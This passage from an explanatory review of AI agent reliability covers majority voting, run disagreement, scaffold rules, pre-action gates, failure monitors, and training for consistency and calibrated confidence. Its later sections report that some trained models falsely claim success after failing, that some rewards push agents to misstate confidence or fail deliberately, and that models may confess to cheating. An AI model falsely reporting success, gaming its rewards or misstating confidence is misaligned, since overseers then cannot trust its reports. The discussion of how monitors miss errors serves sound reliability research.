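$$\sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

The theory behind voting, as *Minority Sentinel* (2026) notes, is Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and almost certain to be wrong if each is more likely to be wrong. Taking the majority answer from five independent runs therefore raises a 60% success rate to about 68% but lowers a 40% rate to about 32%.

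Voting therefore improves consistency more than accuracy. Suppose the airline's agent succeeds 60% of the time on half of its requests and 40% of the time on the rest. A majority vote over five runs leaves average accuracy at 50% but raises outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.13, because it moves each success rate further from 50%. Voting doesn't help the steady agent, since its runs already agree.

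Five runs cost five times as much as one, and they are worth less than five independent opinions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of right answers among N voters whose correctness has an average correlation of ρ:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big).$$

By this measure, N correlated runs are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is never more than 1/ρ. For repeated runs of one agent, ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from some tasks being harder than others. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, that share is about 46% after correcting the Princeton figures for the small number of runs. Five runs are then equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to only about 2.2.

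When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote among sampled answers with less than half the votes, provided the wrong answers are scattered. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this scatter in 74,944 sampled answers from models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Agreement between runs of a reasoning model is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right. Giving confident answers more weight did not beat a plain majority vote in any of 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, once Althoubi had corrected for the number of comparisons.

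Correct answers can also split a vote, because two correct programs seldom match word for word and may be counted as different answers. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples added only 2.0 percentage points on a set of short programming problems and 0.5 on a test of tool calls.

The same paper reports that voting cut accuracy on a mathematics contest, AIME 2025, from 70.0% to 56.7%, and attributes the drop to problems that the model usually gets wrong. Such problems can't explain the whole drop. Even with the worst possible mix of problems, a vote of five independent runs would lower a model's accuracy from 70% by only about 6 points on average. The drop amounts to four of the contest's 30 problems, so some of it may be chance.

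Voting is harder to use when runs have side effects, because an airline can't process the same refund five times and then choose the most common outcome. It could instead have five copies of the agent read the same conversation and booking records and each propose a decision, then carry out only the most common one. The copies have to share one conversation because the customer can't answer five versions of a clarifying question. If the agent asked a misleading question early on, all five votes depend on the answer.

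### Disagreement as a warning

The airline can also send a request to an employee whenever the runs disagree, instead of letting the majority decide. Suppose the erratic agent decides each refund three times and acts only if all three decisions match. They match 28% of the time, and the shared decision is right in 77% of those cases, compared with 60% for a single run. The steady agent's decisions always match, even on the four kinds of request it always gets wrong, so comparing its runs can't reveal those failures.

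*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested this method on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Four models answered each question ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta then simulated the effect of using three runs.

| | Accuracy, one run | Majority of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions on which all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
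| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting barely helped any of the models. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of them, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Most of the withheld answers would have been correct. The figures imply that Claude's majority answer was right on about 73% of the questions where its runs disagreed. An employee who checked all of those answers would catch a little under 60% of Claude's errors, but would spend most of the time confirming correct answers.

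Disagreement between runs detected wrong majority answers with an AUROC ranging from 0.62 for Claude to 0.78 for Gemini. These scores are somewhat optimistic because Mehta reports the best signal for each model. For Gemini, that was the number of different action sequences in ten runs. Disagreement between its answers was almost useless, as the table shows, so a company would have to find out which kind of disagreement detects wrong answers from its own agent.

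Task difficulty explains much of the association between varied runs and wrong answers, because hard questions produce more of both. Mehta measured a question's difficulty by how often all four models got it right. Among easy questions, three models were still 7 to 17 points more accurate on those with consistent runs, but Claude was not. After controlling for difficulty across all questions, the correlation between varied runs and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

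Repeated runs of an agent may disagree because the question is hard. An employee can still use the disagreement to choose which answers to check, since answers to hard questions should be checked anyway. It is less useful to a company deciding when to retry, because retrying rarely helps with hard questions. If difficulty explains the disagreement, a table of past results by type of request might give much the same warning without the extra runs.

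Between 5.5% and 10% of questions had consistent runs and a wrong majority answer, which limits how much this method can achieve. On the hardest questions, about 30% of these cases were acceptable answers worded differently, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

Disagreement between repeated runs detected failures better than asking the model how confident it was. On 100 of the questions, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74 for three models, while their stated confidence scored 0.48 to 0.55. The comparison favours disagreement because it used five complete runs. Stopping runs early wouldn't save much, because agreement at the second step predicted the result with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Mehta puts the cost of three runs at 3 to 15 cents a question. The agents only searched and read documents, so repeating a run did no harm.

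### Rules based on past failures

*FIRE* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) studied failures in which an agent had done the hard part of a task and then lost the result. In one run, an agent wrote a working server, confirmed that it responded, and finished. The server was running inside the agent's session, so it shut down when the session ended, and the test could not reach it.

They turned failures like this into rules that the scaffold applies. The server rule covers tasks described as requiring a service to stay available. If the agent tries to finish without having started the server in a separate session and tested it with a later command, the scaffold tells it to do both. Most rules add a short instruction like this, but two block a command outright. One of those prevents the agent from opening a damaged database before copying it.

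Agarwal and Jain tested three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol in order of price, on 87 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each model attempted every task twice without rules and twice with them.

| | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.8% → 63.2% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 75.3% → 80.5% |
| At least one success (pass@2) | 69.0% → 72.4% | 73.6% → 80.5% | 86.2% → 87.4% |
| Two successes (pass^2) | 50.6% → 54.0% | 55.2% → 60.9% | 64.4% → 73.6% |
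| Tasks with one success and one failure | 16 → 16 | 16 → 17 | 19 → 12 |
| Change in cost | −5.2% | +0.9% | +47.7% |

They conclude that the rules mainly make an agent more reliable on tasks it can already solve some of the time. Sol's results fit that conclusion, since the number of tasks with mixed results fell from 19 to 12. Luna and Terra had as many mixed results with the rules as without them, so their higher pass^2 reflects higher accuracy, not better consistency. None of the three gains in accuracy is statistically significant on its own (Sol's comes closest, with p = 0.09).

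An interruption might help an agent whatever it tells the agent to do. To check, Agarwal and Jain gave Terra 30 tasks under five conditions, with two attempts at each. Fourteen of the tasks matched at least one rule, and on those the results were:

| Condition | Successes in 28 attempts |
|---|---|
| No rules | 11 |
| Real rules | 17 |
| General advice to review the work, at the same moments as the real rules | 10 |
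| Instruction to verify the result before finishing | 11 |
| Instruction to reconsider the solution | 12 |

The agent also took the intended corrective step more often with the real rules, in 22 of 24 attempts compared with 11 to 14 of 24 under the other conditions. In the main comparison, the real rules produced a gain of 25 points over general advice given at the same moments (confidence interval 7 to 46, p = 0.061). This is fairly good evidence that the content of the instructions matters, but 14 tasks are too few to be conclusive.

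The experiment doesn't cover Sol's result, the most impressive one. Sol had a different and much broader set of rules, which triggered on 81 of the 87 tasks and raised the cost by almost half. Sol wasn't also tested with general advice given at the same moments, so nobody can tell how much of its gain came from the rules and how much from the extra work.

Agarwal and Jain also tested the rules on the same tasks they had derived them from. They fixed the rules before the five-condition experiment, used new runs, and kept task names out of the rules, but some rules are narrow. One looks for a particular warning in the log of LaTeX, a typesetting program. The results therefore show that a scaffold can stop known failures from recurring, but they don't show that the rules would prevent failures on new kinds of task. Agarwal and Jain acknowledge this limit and disclose that they co-founded Failproof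 AI, which develops the software for running such rules. They have published their data, but an independent test on new tasks would be more convincing.

Narrow rules might still suit the airline because it receives the same kinds of request every day, so a rule that prevents last month's mistake will probably be useful next month. Writing the rules takes expert time, though, and Agarwal and Jain didn't record how many hours they spent. Rules are also applied to the wrong tasks when their matching conditions are too broad. An early version applied a rule about exact text replacement to a chess task because the instructions contained a phrase meaning "one per line".

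A scaffold can also supply rules before the agent acts. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes IRMA, which rewrites the input to include the relevant policies and suggested tools. On τ-bench, IRMA clearly outperformed other prompting methods on pass^5.

### Checks before an action

A second model can review each tool call before the scaffold carries it out. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), the reviewer might detect that the agent is about to book a flight without checking for available seats, and send it back to check. The best configuration raised success on τ²-bench from 48.7% to 55.8%. The share of failures that involved breaking a policy fell from 31% to 18%. The reviewer was sometimes too strict, and flagged responses that contained only a tool call.

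A reviewer as large as the agent adds a lot of computation to each step. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) presents a check for coding agents that takes less computation and needs only the text the agent produces. A small open model with 4 billion parameters, called the draft model, processes the agent's last three steps and calculates how improbable each token is, separately for the agent's reasoning and its commands. Before a failure, the reasoning tokens tend to be less probable than usual and the command tokens more probable, so a single average would cancel out part of the signal.

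A simple statistical model uses these figures to estimate the chance that the next command will run without an error. If the chance is too low, the gate blocks the command and sends the agent a hint to plan again. The agent's own model stays as it is, but Grotov and Malykh had to train the draft model on 10,000 earlier runs. Each check takes about a tenth of a second.

In tests with Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open coding model, the gate's predictions had an AUROC of about 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the agent's stated confidence.

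| | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code (data analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that failed | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Tokens used per task | −14% | −19% |
| Tasks completed | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |
| Failing commands blocked | 72% | 69% |
| Working commands blocked | 14% | 16% |

The gate reduced errors and token use, but the agent completed fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The token saving on that benchmark was 14% overall but about 4% per completed task. On DA-Code, the saving was about 18% by both measures. The figures come from single runs, so the five-point fall in completed tasks could be partly chance.

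Grotov and Malykh give two reasons for the lower success: planning again doesn't always work, and the gate sometimes blocks good commands. Out of 100 commands on SWE-bench Verified, the gate would correctly block about 15 and wrongly block about 11. A third reason may be that failed commands are useful. A programmer often runs code to see the error message, and an agent whose command is blocked doesn't get one.

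A gate trained on error messages would also miss failures in many other jobs, such as a refund for the wrong booking, which runs without any error. Grotov and Malykh did not measure whether the gate made repeated runs agree more often, so their results support using it to save money on some coding work, but not to make an agent more consistent.

### Retrying when uncertainty is high

A scaffold can also generate a step again when the model is uncertain. Almeida, Dasari and colleagues tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, using GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 to repair real software. Their method estimates uncertainty at each step, carries the estimate forward through the run, and resamples when confidence is low. It raised the success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points, but runs took 1.2 to 3 times as long.

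*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with three much smaller models writing short programs. After a model wrote a program, a detector estimated the model's uncertainty from its internal activity, and if uncertainty was high, the model wrote a new one. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points in five of six tests. The detector's estimates were only weakly related to correctness, so the model often replaced a good program with a worse one.

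That result is less serious than it looks. On HumanEval, one of the two benchmarks, the reported changes are all multiples of about 3.2 points, which suggests a test set of 31 problems. Each drop in score would then amount to one to three problems.

Rakasi and colleagues also found that rewriting a program until it passed the tests raised accuracy by 6 to 26 points, but the same tests decided the final score. The method amounts to taking up to five attempts and keeping one that is known to be right, so it was almost certain to raise accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that running tests is the only reliable trigger for a correction. The airline couldn't use this method, because there is no such test for refunds.

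The two studies differ in model size, task length and how they measured uncertainty, and any of these could explain the conflicting results. Resampling can also help simply because it gives the agent another try, even if the uncertainty estimate is worthless. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare uncertainty-based resampling with resampling the same number of randomly chosen steps.

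### Accurate monitors that do harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues made that kind of comparison in *The Intervention Paradox* (2026). They trained a small model to predict from each step whether a run would fail, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on tasks it hadn't seen. When the model predicted failure, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

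On HotpotQA, success fell in nearly every case. MiniMax-M2.1 dropped from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while GLM-4.7 lost at most about 4 points. For Qwen-3-8B, Vasudev and colleagues also tried simpler rules for when to undo an action:

| When the scaffold undid an action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57% |
| When the monitor predicted failure | 51% |
| At random, equally often | 49% |
| At any step after the fifth | 53% |

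The monitor was barely better than chance at choosing when to step in. Almost all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps of runs that would otherwise have succeeded immediately. An interrupted agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search, which triggered more interruptions.

The AUROC of 0.94 may also overstate the monitor's ability to judge individual steps. It compares steps from different tasks, so a monitor can raise its score by recognising hard questions, and interrupting the agent can't do much to help with a question it can't answer.

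Vasudev and colleagues describe the effect of an intervention with three numbers: the share of runs that fail without it (p), the share of those failures that it rescues (r), and the share of successes that it spoils (d). The success rate changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

so stepping in pays only if p is greater than d/(r + d). In a trial on 50 ALFWorld household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and the intervention raised success by between 4 and 5 points. On the full set of 202 tasks, the best result was a gain of 2.8 points. An agent that nearly always fails has few successes to spoil.

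The values of r and d don't measure the effects of the intervention alone, because they come from comparing two separate runs of each task. If the erratic agent ran twice with no intervention, the second run would appear to rescue 60% of the failures and spoil 40% of the successes, though the formula would correctly give no overall change. The trial that Vasudev and colleagues recommend amounts to an ordinary comparison of success rates with and without the monitor. Fifty tasks are enough to reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but far too few to detect a gain of 3 points.

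In calculations that assume perfect prediction, stepping in only on HotpotQA runs that would have failed adds 4 to 8 points, while completing two runs and always picking the better one adds 7 to 11. This favours choosing between finished runs where repeating them is safe, although no real selector is perfect.

#### False alarms and shared blind spots

A monitor that only alerts an employee can't disrupt the agent's work, but its false alarms still take up the employee's time, and they make up a larger share of alerts as the agent improves. Suppose an agent gets 990 of 1,000 refunds right, and a monitor has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the draft-model gate on SWE-bench Verified. The monitor would catch about seven of the ten wrong refunds and raise about 139 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 20 would be real. Employees who see that many false alarms may stop reading the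 alerts carefully.

A second monitor reduces the misses only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If two monitors each miss 28% of errors independently, about 8% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 28% still get past both. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will miss different errors, since three such models mostly made the same wrong forecasts on SWE-bench Pro. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling a reviewer to look for bugs improves its calibration, but the reviewer may still overlook the same errors.

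Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment are more likely to be independent. *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a structured record of what the tools have returned and checks proposed changes against it before they take effect. This kind of check could stop the airline agent from refunding a booking that the policy excludes. It wouldn't stop a permitted refund on the Boston booking when the customer meant Denver, unless the record also included which trip the customer had asked about. Extracting that from the conversation takes a language model, which could make the same mistake as the agent. The airline could instead show the customer the booking and ask for confirmation before issuing the refund.

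## Training agents to be consistent and to know when they will fail

A developer who controls a model's parameters can train the model instead of working around its faults. The usual method for agents is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task several times, a program scores each run, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the choices in the better runs more likely. One widely used version, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each run's score with the average score for the same task. If the airline agent gets a practice refund right in two runs out of eight, training reinforces what it did in those two and discourages what it did in the other six.

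### What each objective rewards

Training usually maximises average success, so a small gain in the success probability p is worth the same on every task. If the developer maximises pass@k or pass^k instead, the value of a gain depends on p. It equals the slope of each formula:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}, \qquad \frac{d}{dp}\,p^k = k\,p^{k-1}.$$

| Value of a small gain, k = 5 | Task with p = 0.2 | Task with p = 0.9 |
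|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 |
| pass@5 | 2.05 | 0.0005 |
| pass^5 | 0.008 | 3.28 |

Pass@5 rewards progress on the hard task about 4,000 times as much as the same progress on the nearly solved one, while pass^5 favors the nearly solved task by a factor of about 400. The airline needs every run to succeed, so pass^5 is closer to what it wants, but an agent trained only on pass^5 would learn almost nothing about difficult requests.

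Training on outcome consistency itself would be worse. Its formula is (2p − 1)², which has a slope of −2.4 at a success rate of p = 0.2. An agent with that success rate on a task would score higher by failing more often, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures, and this would be an extreme case.

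*RSPO* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares two models to show that the choice of objective can reverse their ranking. The first averages a reward of 6, and the better of its two attempts also averages 6, so it must get 6 every time. The second averages 5, but the better of its two attempts averages 7.5. Training for average reward favours the first model, while training for the best of two attempts favours the second. The airline can't pick the better of two finished refunds, so it should also care about the worse attempt, which averages 6 for the first model and 2.5 for the second.

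Much of the recent work on new training objectives favours hard tasks. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), for example, proposes minimising the expected time to the first success. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts is 1/p. A small increase in p then reduces that number by about 25 times the increase at p = 0.2, but only about 1.2 times the increase at p = 0.9. This objective suits a mathematician who can check each proof and try again.

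### Why consistency can conflict with learning

GRPO trains a model on differences in reward between runs of the same task. If every run fails, each run's reward equals the group average, so the task contributes nothing to the update. *POPE* (2026) describes the result as a feedback loop in which a model gets better at easy problems and stops learning on hard ones.

The same thing happens when every run succeeds. With eight runs per task, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time gets eight successes in 43% of groups. At 99% success the figure is 92%, and at 99.9% it is more than 99%. Ordinary training therefore provides very little signal in the range that Rabanser and colleagues think autonomous agents need to reach. Pass^k puts more weight on nearly solved tasks, but it can't create failures in groups that have none. The developer has to do many more runs or find harder versions of the same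 requests.

Some evidence also supports Rabanser and colleagues' concern that training for consistency could limit exploration. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that other methods that train for pass@k matched its own method on pass@32 but had substantially lower pass@1. So encouraging variety can make a single attempt less likely to succeed.

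The same paper tested a compromise that encourages exploration early in training and dependability later. Starting with a strong preference for exploration and then switching to average reward gave no better pass@1 than a moderate preference for exploration throughout. This result is discouraging for simple schedules, though many others remain untested.

*RiskPO* (2025) applies a risk-averse objective to bundles of several questions, and reports that this strengthened exploration and improved results in mathematics and programming. This looks like a counterexample, but emphasising the bundles with poor results probably directs training towards hard questions, as pass@k does. It doesn't necessarily make repeated runs of one question agree.

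Published work that trains agents directly for consistency is hard to find. The closest result is from *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025), which studies mathematics models. Its method changes how strongly training reinforces text that the model generates with little uncertainty, depending on whether the answer was correct. The worst score among 32 sampled answers to each problem rose by 6.1 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 7.8 points for one with 7 billion. This measure is the same as pass^32 when answers are marked right or wrong.

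That study measured worst-case accuracy but didn't train for it. Average accuracy also rose, and pass^32 normally rises with it, so the result doesn't show a separate effect on consistency. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) proposes reinforcement learning for reliable agents in a simulated supply chain, but the rewards it describes are based on stock and backlog costs, which measure how well a single run went and not how much runs vary.

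### More dependable solutions or new ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more dependable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or also lets it solve new ones. They usually test this by comparing pass@k before and after training. If training only makes known solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up when both models get many attempts.

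Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested Qwen3-14B on 30 mathematics problems before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts per problem, the original model solved 20 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model also failed all ten problems that the original had failed. Verma concludes that this kind of training makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve but doesn't expand its abilities, and cancelled a longer training run because of the result.

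The reversal at 64 attempts is a difference of one problem, so it could easily be chance. The ten unsolved problems are better evidence, although Verma acknowledges that the sample is small and that other researchers' longer training recipes might do more. The trained model also gained about 4.8 points at 4 to 16 attempts, more than at one attempt. This suggests that it improved mostly on problems it had seldom solved, and less on those it already solved most of the time.

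Verma also had the original and trained models score the same 2,048 tokens to see where training had changed the probabilities. Half of the total change fell on 5% of the tokens, mostly where the original model had spread its probability over several possible next tokens. Repeated runs tend to diverge at such points, as the answers about Feynman did at "Queens" and "New York City". If training makes the successful option much more likely than the others, runs should become both more accurate and more alike. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though, because a token that already has a probability of 99.9% can hardly become more probable. Verma did not repeat the measurement on agents that use tools.

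In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that, for agents, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts they tried. They trained small Qwen3 models on four interactive tasks: crossing a grid, writing programs with test feedback, calling tools and querying a database. They also varied how many turns an agent could take. The table gives pass@8 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

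| | Original, quarter of turns | GRPO | BudgetMix | Original, all turns | GRPO | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid (FrozenLake) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 40.8% | 58.5% | 78.0% | 79.6% |
| Programs (DeepCoder-MT) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Tools (BFCL) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 10.5% | 37.8% | 45.0% | 47.2% |
| Database (InterCode-SQL) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 33.1% | 40.8% | 49.4% | 50.4% |

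GRPO helped a great deal when the agent had all its turns but hurt performance when it had only a quarter of them. BudgetMix, the researchers' variation, gives each practice task a randomly chosen turn limit.

The two sides of the dispute may disagree less than they appear to. If a task needs 20 correct choices in a row and the model makes each one correctly 70% of the time, a whole run succeeds 0.08% of the time, and 64 attempts have only a 5% chance of containing a success. If training raises each choice to 90%, a run succeeds 12% of the time and 64 attempts almost always contain a success. The trained agent appears to have gained a new ability, although the original model already made each choice correctly most of the time. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that the original model assigned the trained agent's individual actions almost as much probability as its own, but the trained model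 assigned complete successful runs a far higher probability than the original did.

The original model's pass@k is therefore a poor guide to what training can achieve. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model and sets no upper limit on performance after training. Zhu and colleagues report that *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), which introduced the combined measure of attempts and turns, had also found agents that surpassed their original models.

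#### Better recovery without more careful actions

To see where the gains came from, Zhu and colleagues compared the next actions of the original and trained models in identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid ones. After the researchers inserted a wrong action, it chose better in about two thirds of cases. Starting from the same errors, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and 51.3% of the grid tasks, while the original completed 22.9% and 38.6%.

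This helps an agent that can try again. For the airline the result is mixed, because a refund can't be reversed once the bank has paid it out. During ordinary training on the programming task, whole runs succeeded more often while the quality of individual steps fell. A developer who looked only at completed tasks would have missed the decline.

BudgetMix largely prevented that decline, probably because an agent with few turns may not have enough left to fix a mistake. But it treats harmless and irreversible mistakes the same. All the main results are for pass@8, so we can't tell from them whether repeated runs agree more often after training.

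### Training confidence against the final outcome

Reinforcement learning can also change how an agent reports its confidence. Hathidara, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, compared the agent's confidence with the outcome of the whole run, whereas earlier methods compared it with the correctness of a single answer or step. The agent stated a confidence with every action, and if the run failed, every step counted as a failure.

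For each step, the agent earned one minus the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. This Brier reward favours truthful forecasts because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of success earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, but 0.70 by stating 0% and 0.43 by stating 90%. GRPO already uses several attempts at each task, so no extra attempts are needed to get the outcomes that serve as labels.

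#### Recorded runs

Hathidara first trained on recorded runs from three text environments: ALFWorld (the household simulation), TextWorld (a set of text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 on ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 on TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. In each environment, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step.

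Some of this gain came from the agent's position in the run. A predictor that used only step number and output length scored 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained agent in the first two environments. After Hathidara statistically controlled for step number and length, the trained agent scored 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81. The untrained agent's scores were all close to 0.5, so training had added information beyond those two measures, especially in the online shop.

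The exact form of the reward mattered little for ranking. Six versions gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, with no reliable difference between them. One used the absolute gap, which encourages exaggeration. An agent can exaggerate and still rank its successes above its failures, so a proper scoring rule is needed mainly for calibration.

#### Live runs

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own new attempts at ALFWorld tasks. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, all based on the Brier score.

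| | Untrained | After training, four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.250 | 0.044–0.054 |
| AUROC, first step | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| AUROC within the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Success rate of the most confident tenth of early steps | 49% | 56–66% |
| Tasks completed | 20% | 19–20% |

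Calibration improved a lot, but mostly because average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so an agent that always stated 5.7% confidence would have had a Brier score of 0.054. The best trained version beat that constant forecast by about 18%, and the worst matched it. Over the first three steps, the trained agents beat the constant forecast by between 2% and 15%.

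One of the rewards also gave the agent an incentive to misstate its confidence. It included a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to stop the agent from always stating 0% or 100%. With that bonus, an agent with a 5.7% chance of success earns the most reward by stating about 18%. This may explain why that version ended with a calibration error of 0.115, about twice that of the two versions that rewarded differences in confidence between steps.

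After training, the agent's confidence at the first step reflected the difficulty of the task, before it had received any feedback. Its ability to distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task did not detectably change on ALFWorld, and no version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance.

Even the gain in telling easy tasks from hard ones was modest, because the untrained agent could already do this after some feedback. When Hathidara let each agent attempt only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, the trained agents succeeded on 35% to 36% of them and the untrained agent on 36%. Training mainly helped the agent recognise hard tasks earlier. That could save a few steps on each task it would fail, but it wouldn't help much in choosing which tasks to send to a person.

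The results were more hopeful in TextWorld, where training also improved the agent's ability to distinguish between attempts at the same task. AUROC rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Hathidara suggests that progress requires a reward that directly contrasts attempts at the same task.

These results need to be replicated before anyone applies them to a customer-service agent. Each live version came from a single training run, so some of the differences between them may be due to chance. A 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar gain on ALFWorld, where AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, but it was tested on fewer tasks. The live test on WebShop was inconclusive because the agent rarely succeeded. Text games also have fixed rules and no customers. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time has far more obvious failures to learn from than one that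 succeeds 95% of the time.

### Rewards for admitting doubt

Ordinary grading gives an agent no reason to stop when it predicts that it will probably fail. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) analyses tests that award a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Only one of the popular leaderboard evaluations the paper reviewed, WildBench, gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. A 2026 article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, makes the same objection in its title.

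The problem doesn't disappear as models improve. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. For example, an agent can't know which booking to refund if the customer doesn't specify one.

If the developer scores practice refunds the same way, an agent that hands a difficult request to an employee earns no more than one that pays the wrong person. Training will then favour guessing. The remedy is to make a wrong action cost more than stopping. If a correct refund earns 1 point, deferral earns 0 and a wrong refund loses λ points, acting pays only when

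$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 4 points produces the 80% threshold that suited the airline's costs.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reward for answering "I don't know". It reports that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, particularly in larger models. The experiments used questions with single answers, including mathematics problems, so they don't show how an agent would behave halfway through a task.

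The reward for deferring has to suit the agent's current ability. If deferral earns 0.8 and the agent succeeds only 20% of the time, it will earn the most by deferring every task, and will then have no successful runs to learn from. The reward also can't help an agent like Agent A, whose confidence never changes.

### Training agents to admit failure afterwards

An agent that has failed can still limit the damage by reporting the failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to such reporting when training rewards only task performance. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model combines four numbers to reach a target. They ran the same reinforcement learning 20 times, each time starting from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to report its failures.

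The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. On average, training lowered the admission rate only slightly, from 68% to 63%. Half of the models had a higher rate than the starting model, and half had a lower one. In the remaining failures, the model either ended without comment or falsely claimed success, and these false claims made up 9% to 28% of all failures.

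Admissions ranged from 19% to 85% across training runs that used the same random seed and data and differed only in how the computer grouped its calculations. Rounding errors can therefore change a model's character during training as well as its answers in use. Eight retrainings of a 32-billion-parameter model also differed widely, although their success rates on the task varied more too.

A second experiment suggests why. The researchers trained models to use the phrase "Thanks for the question" without any cue in the prompt for when to use it, and after retraining the models used it between 0% and 90% of the time. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Behaviour that training leaves unspecified can drift in any direction, so a company that buys a new version of an agent should test again whether it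 admits mistakes, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising models for moving away from their starting behaviour on failed answers. The penalty lowered task performance in the smallest models but slightly raised it in models with 7 billion parameters.

#### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI has tried rewarding honest reports directly. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe training a model to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, states whether the answer achieved it, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the original answer, so the model can admit to cheating without losing the reward it got by cheating.

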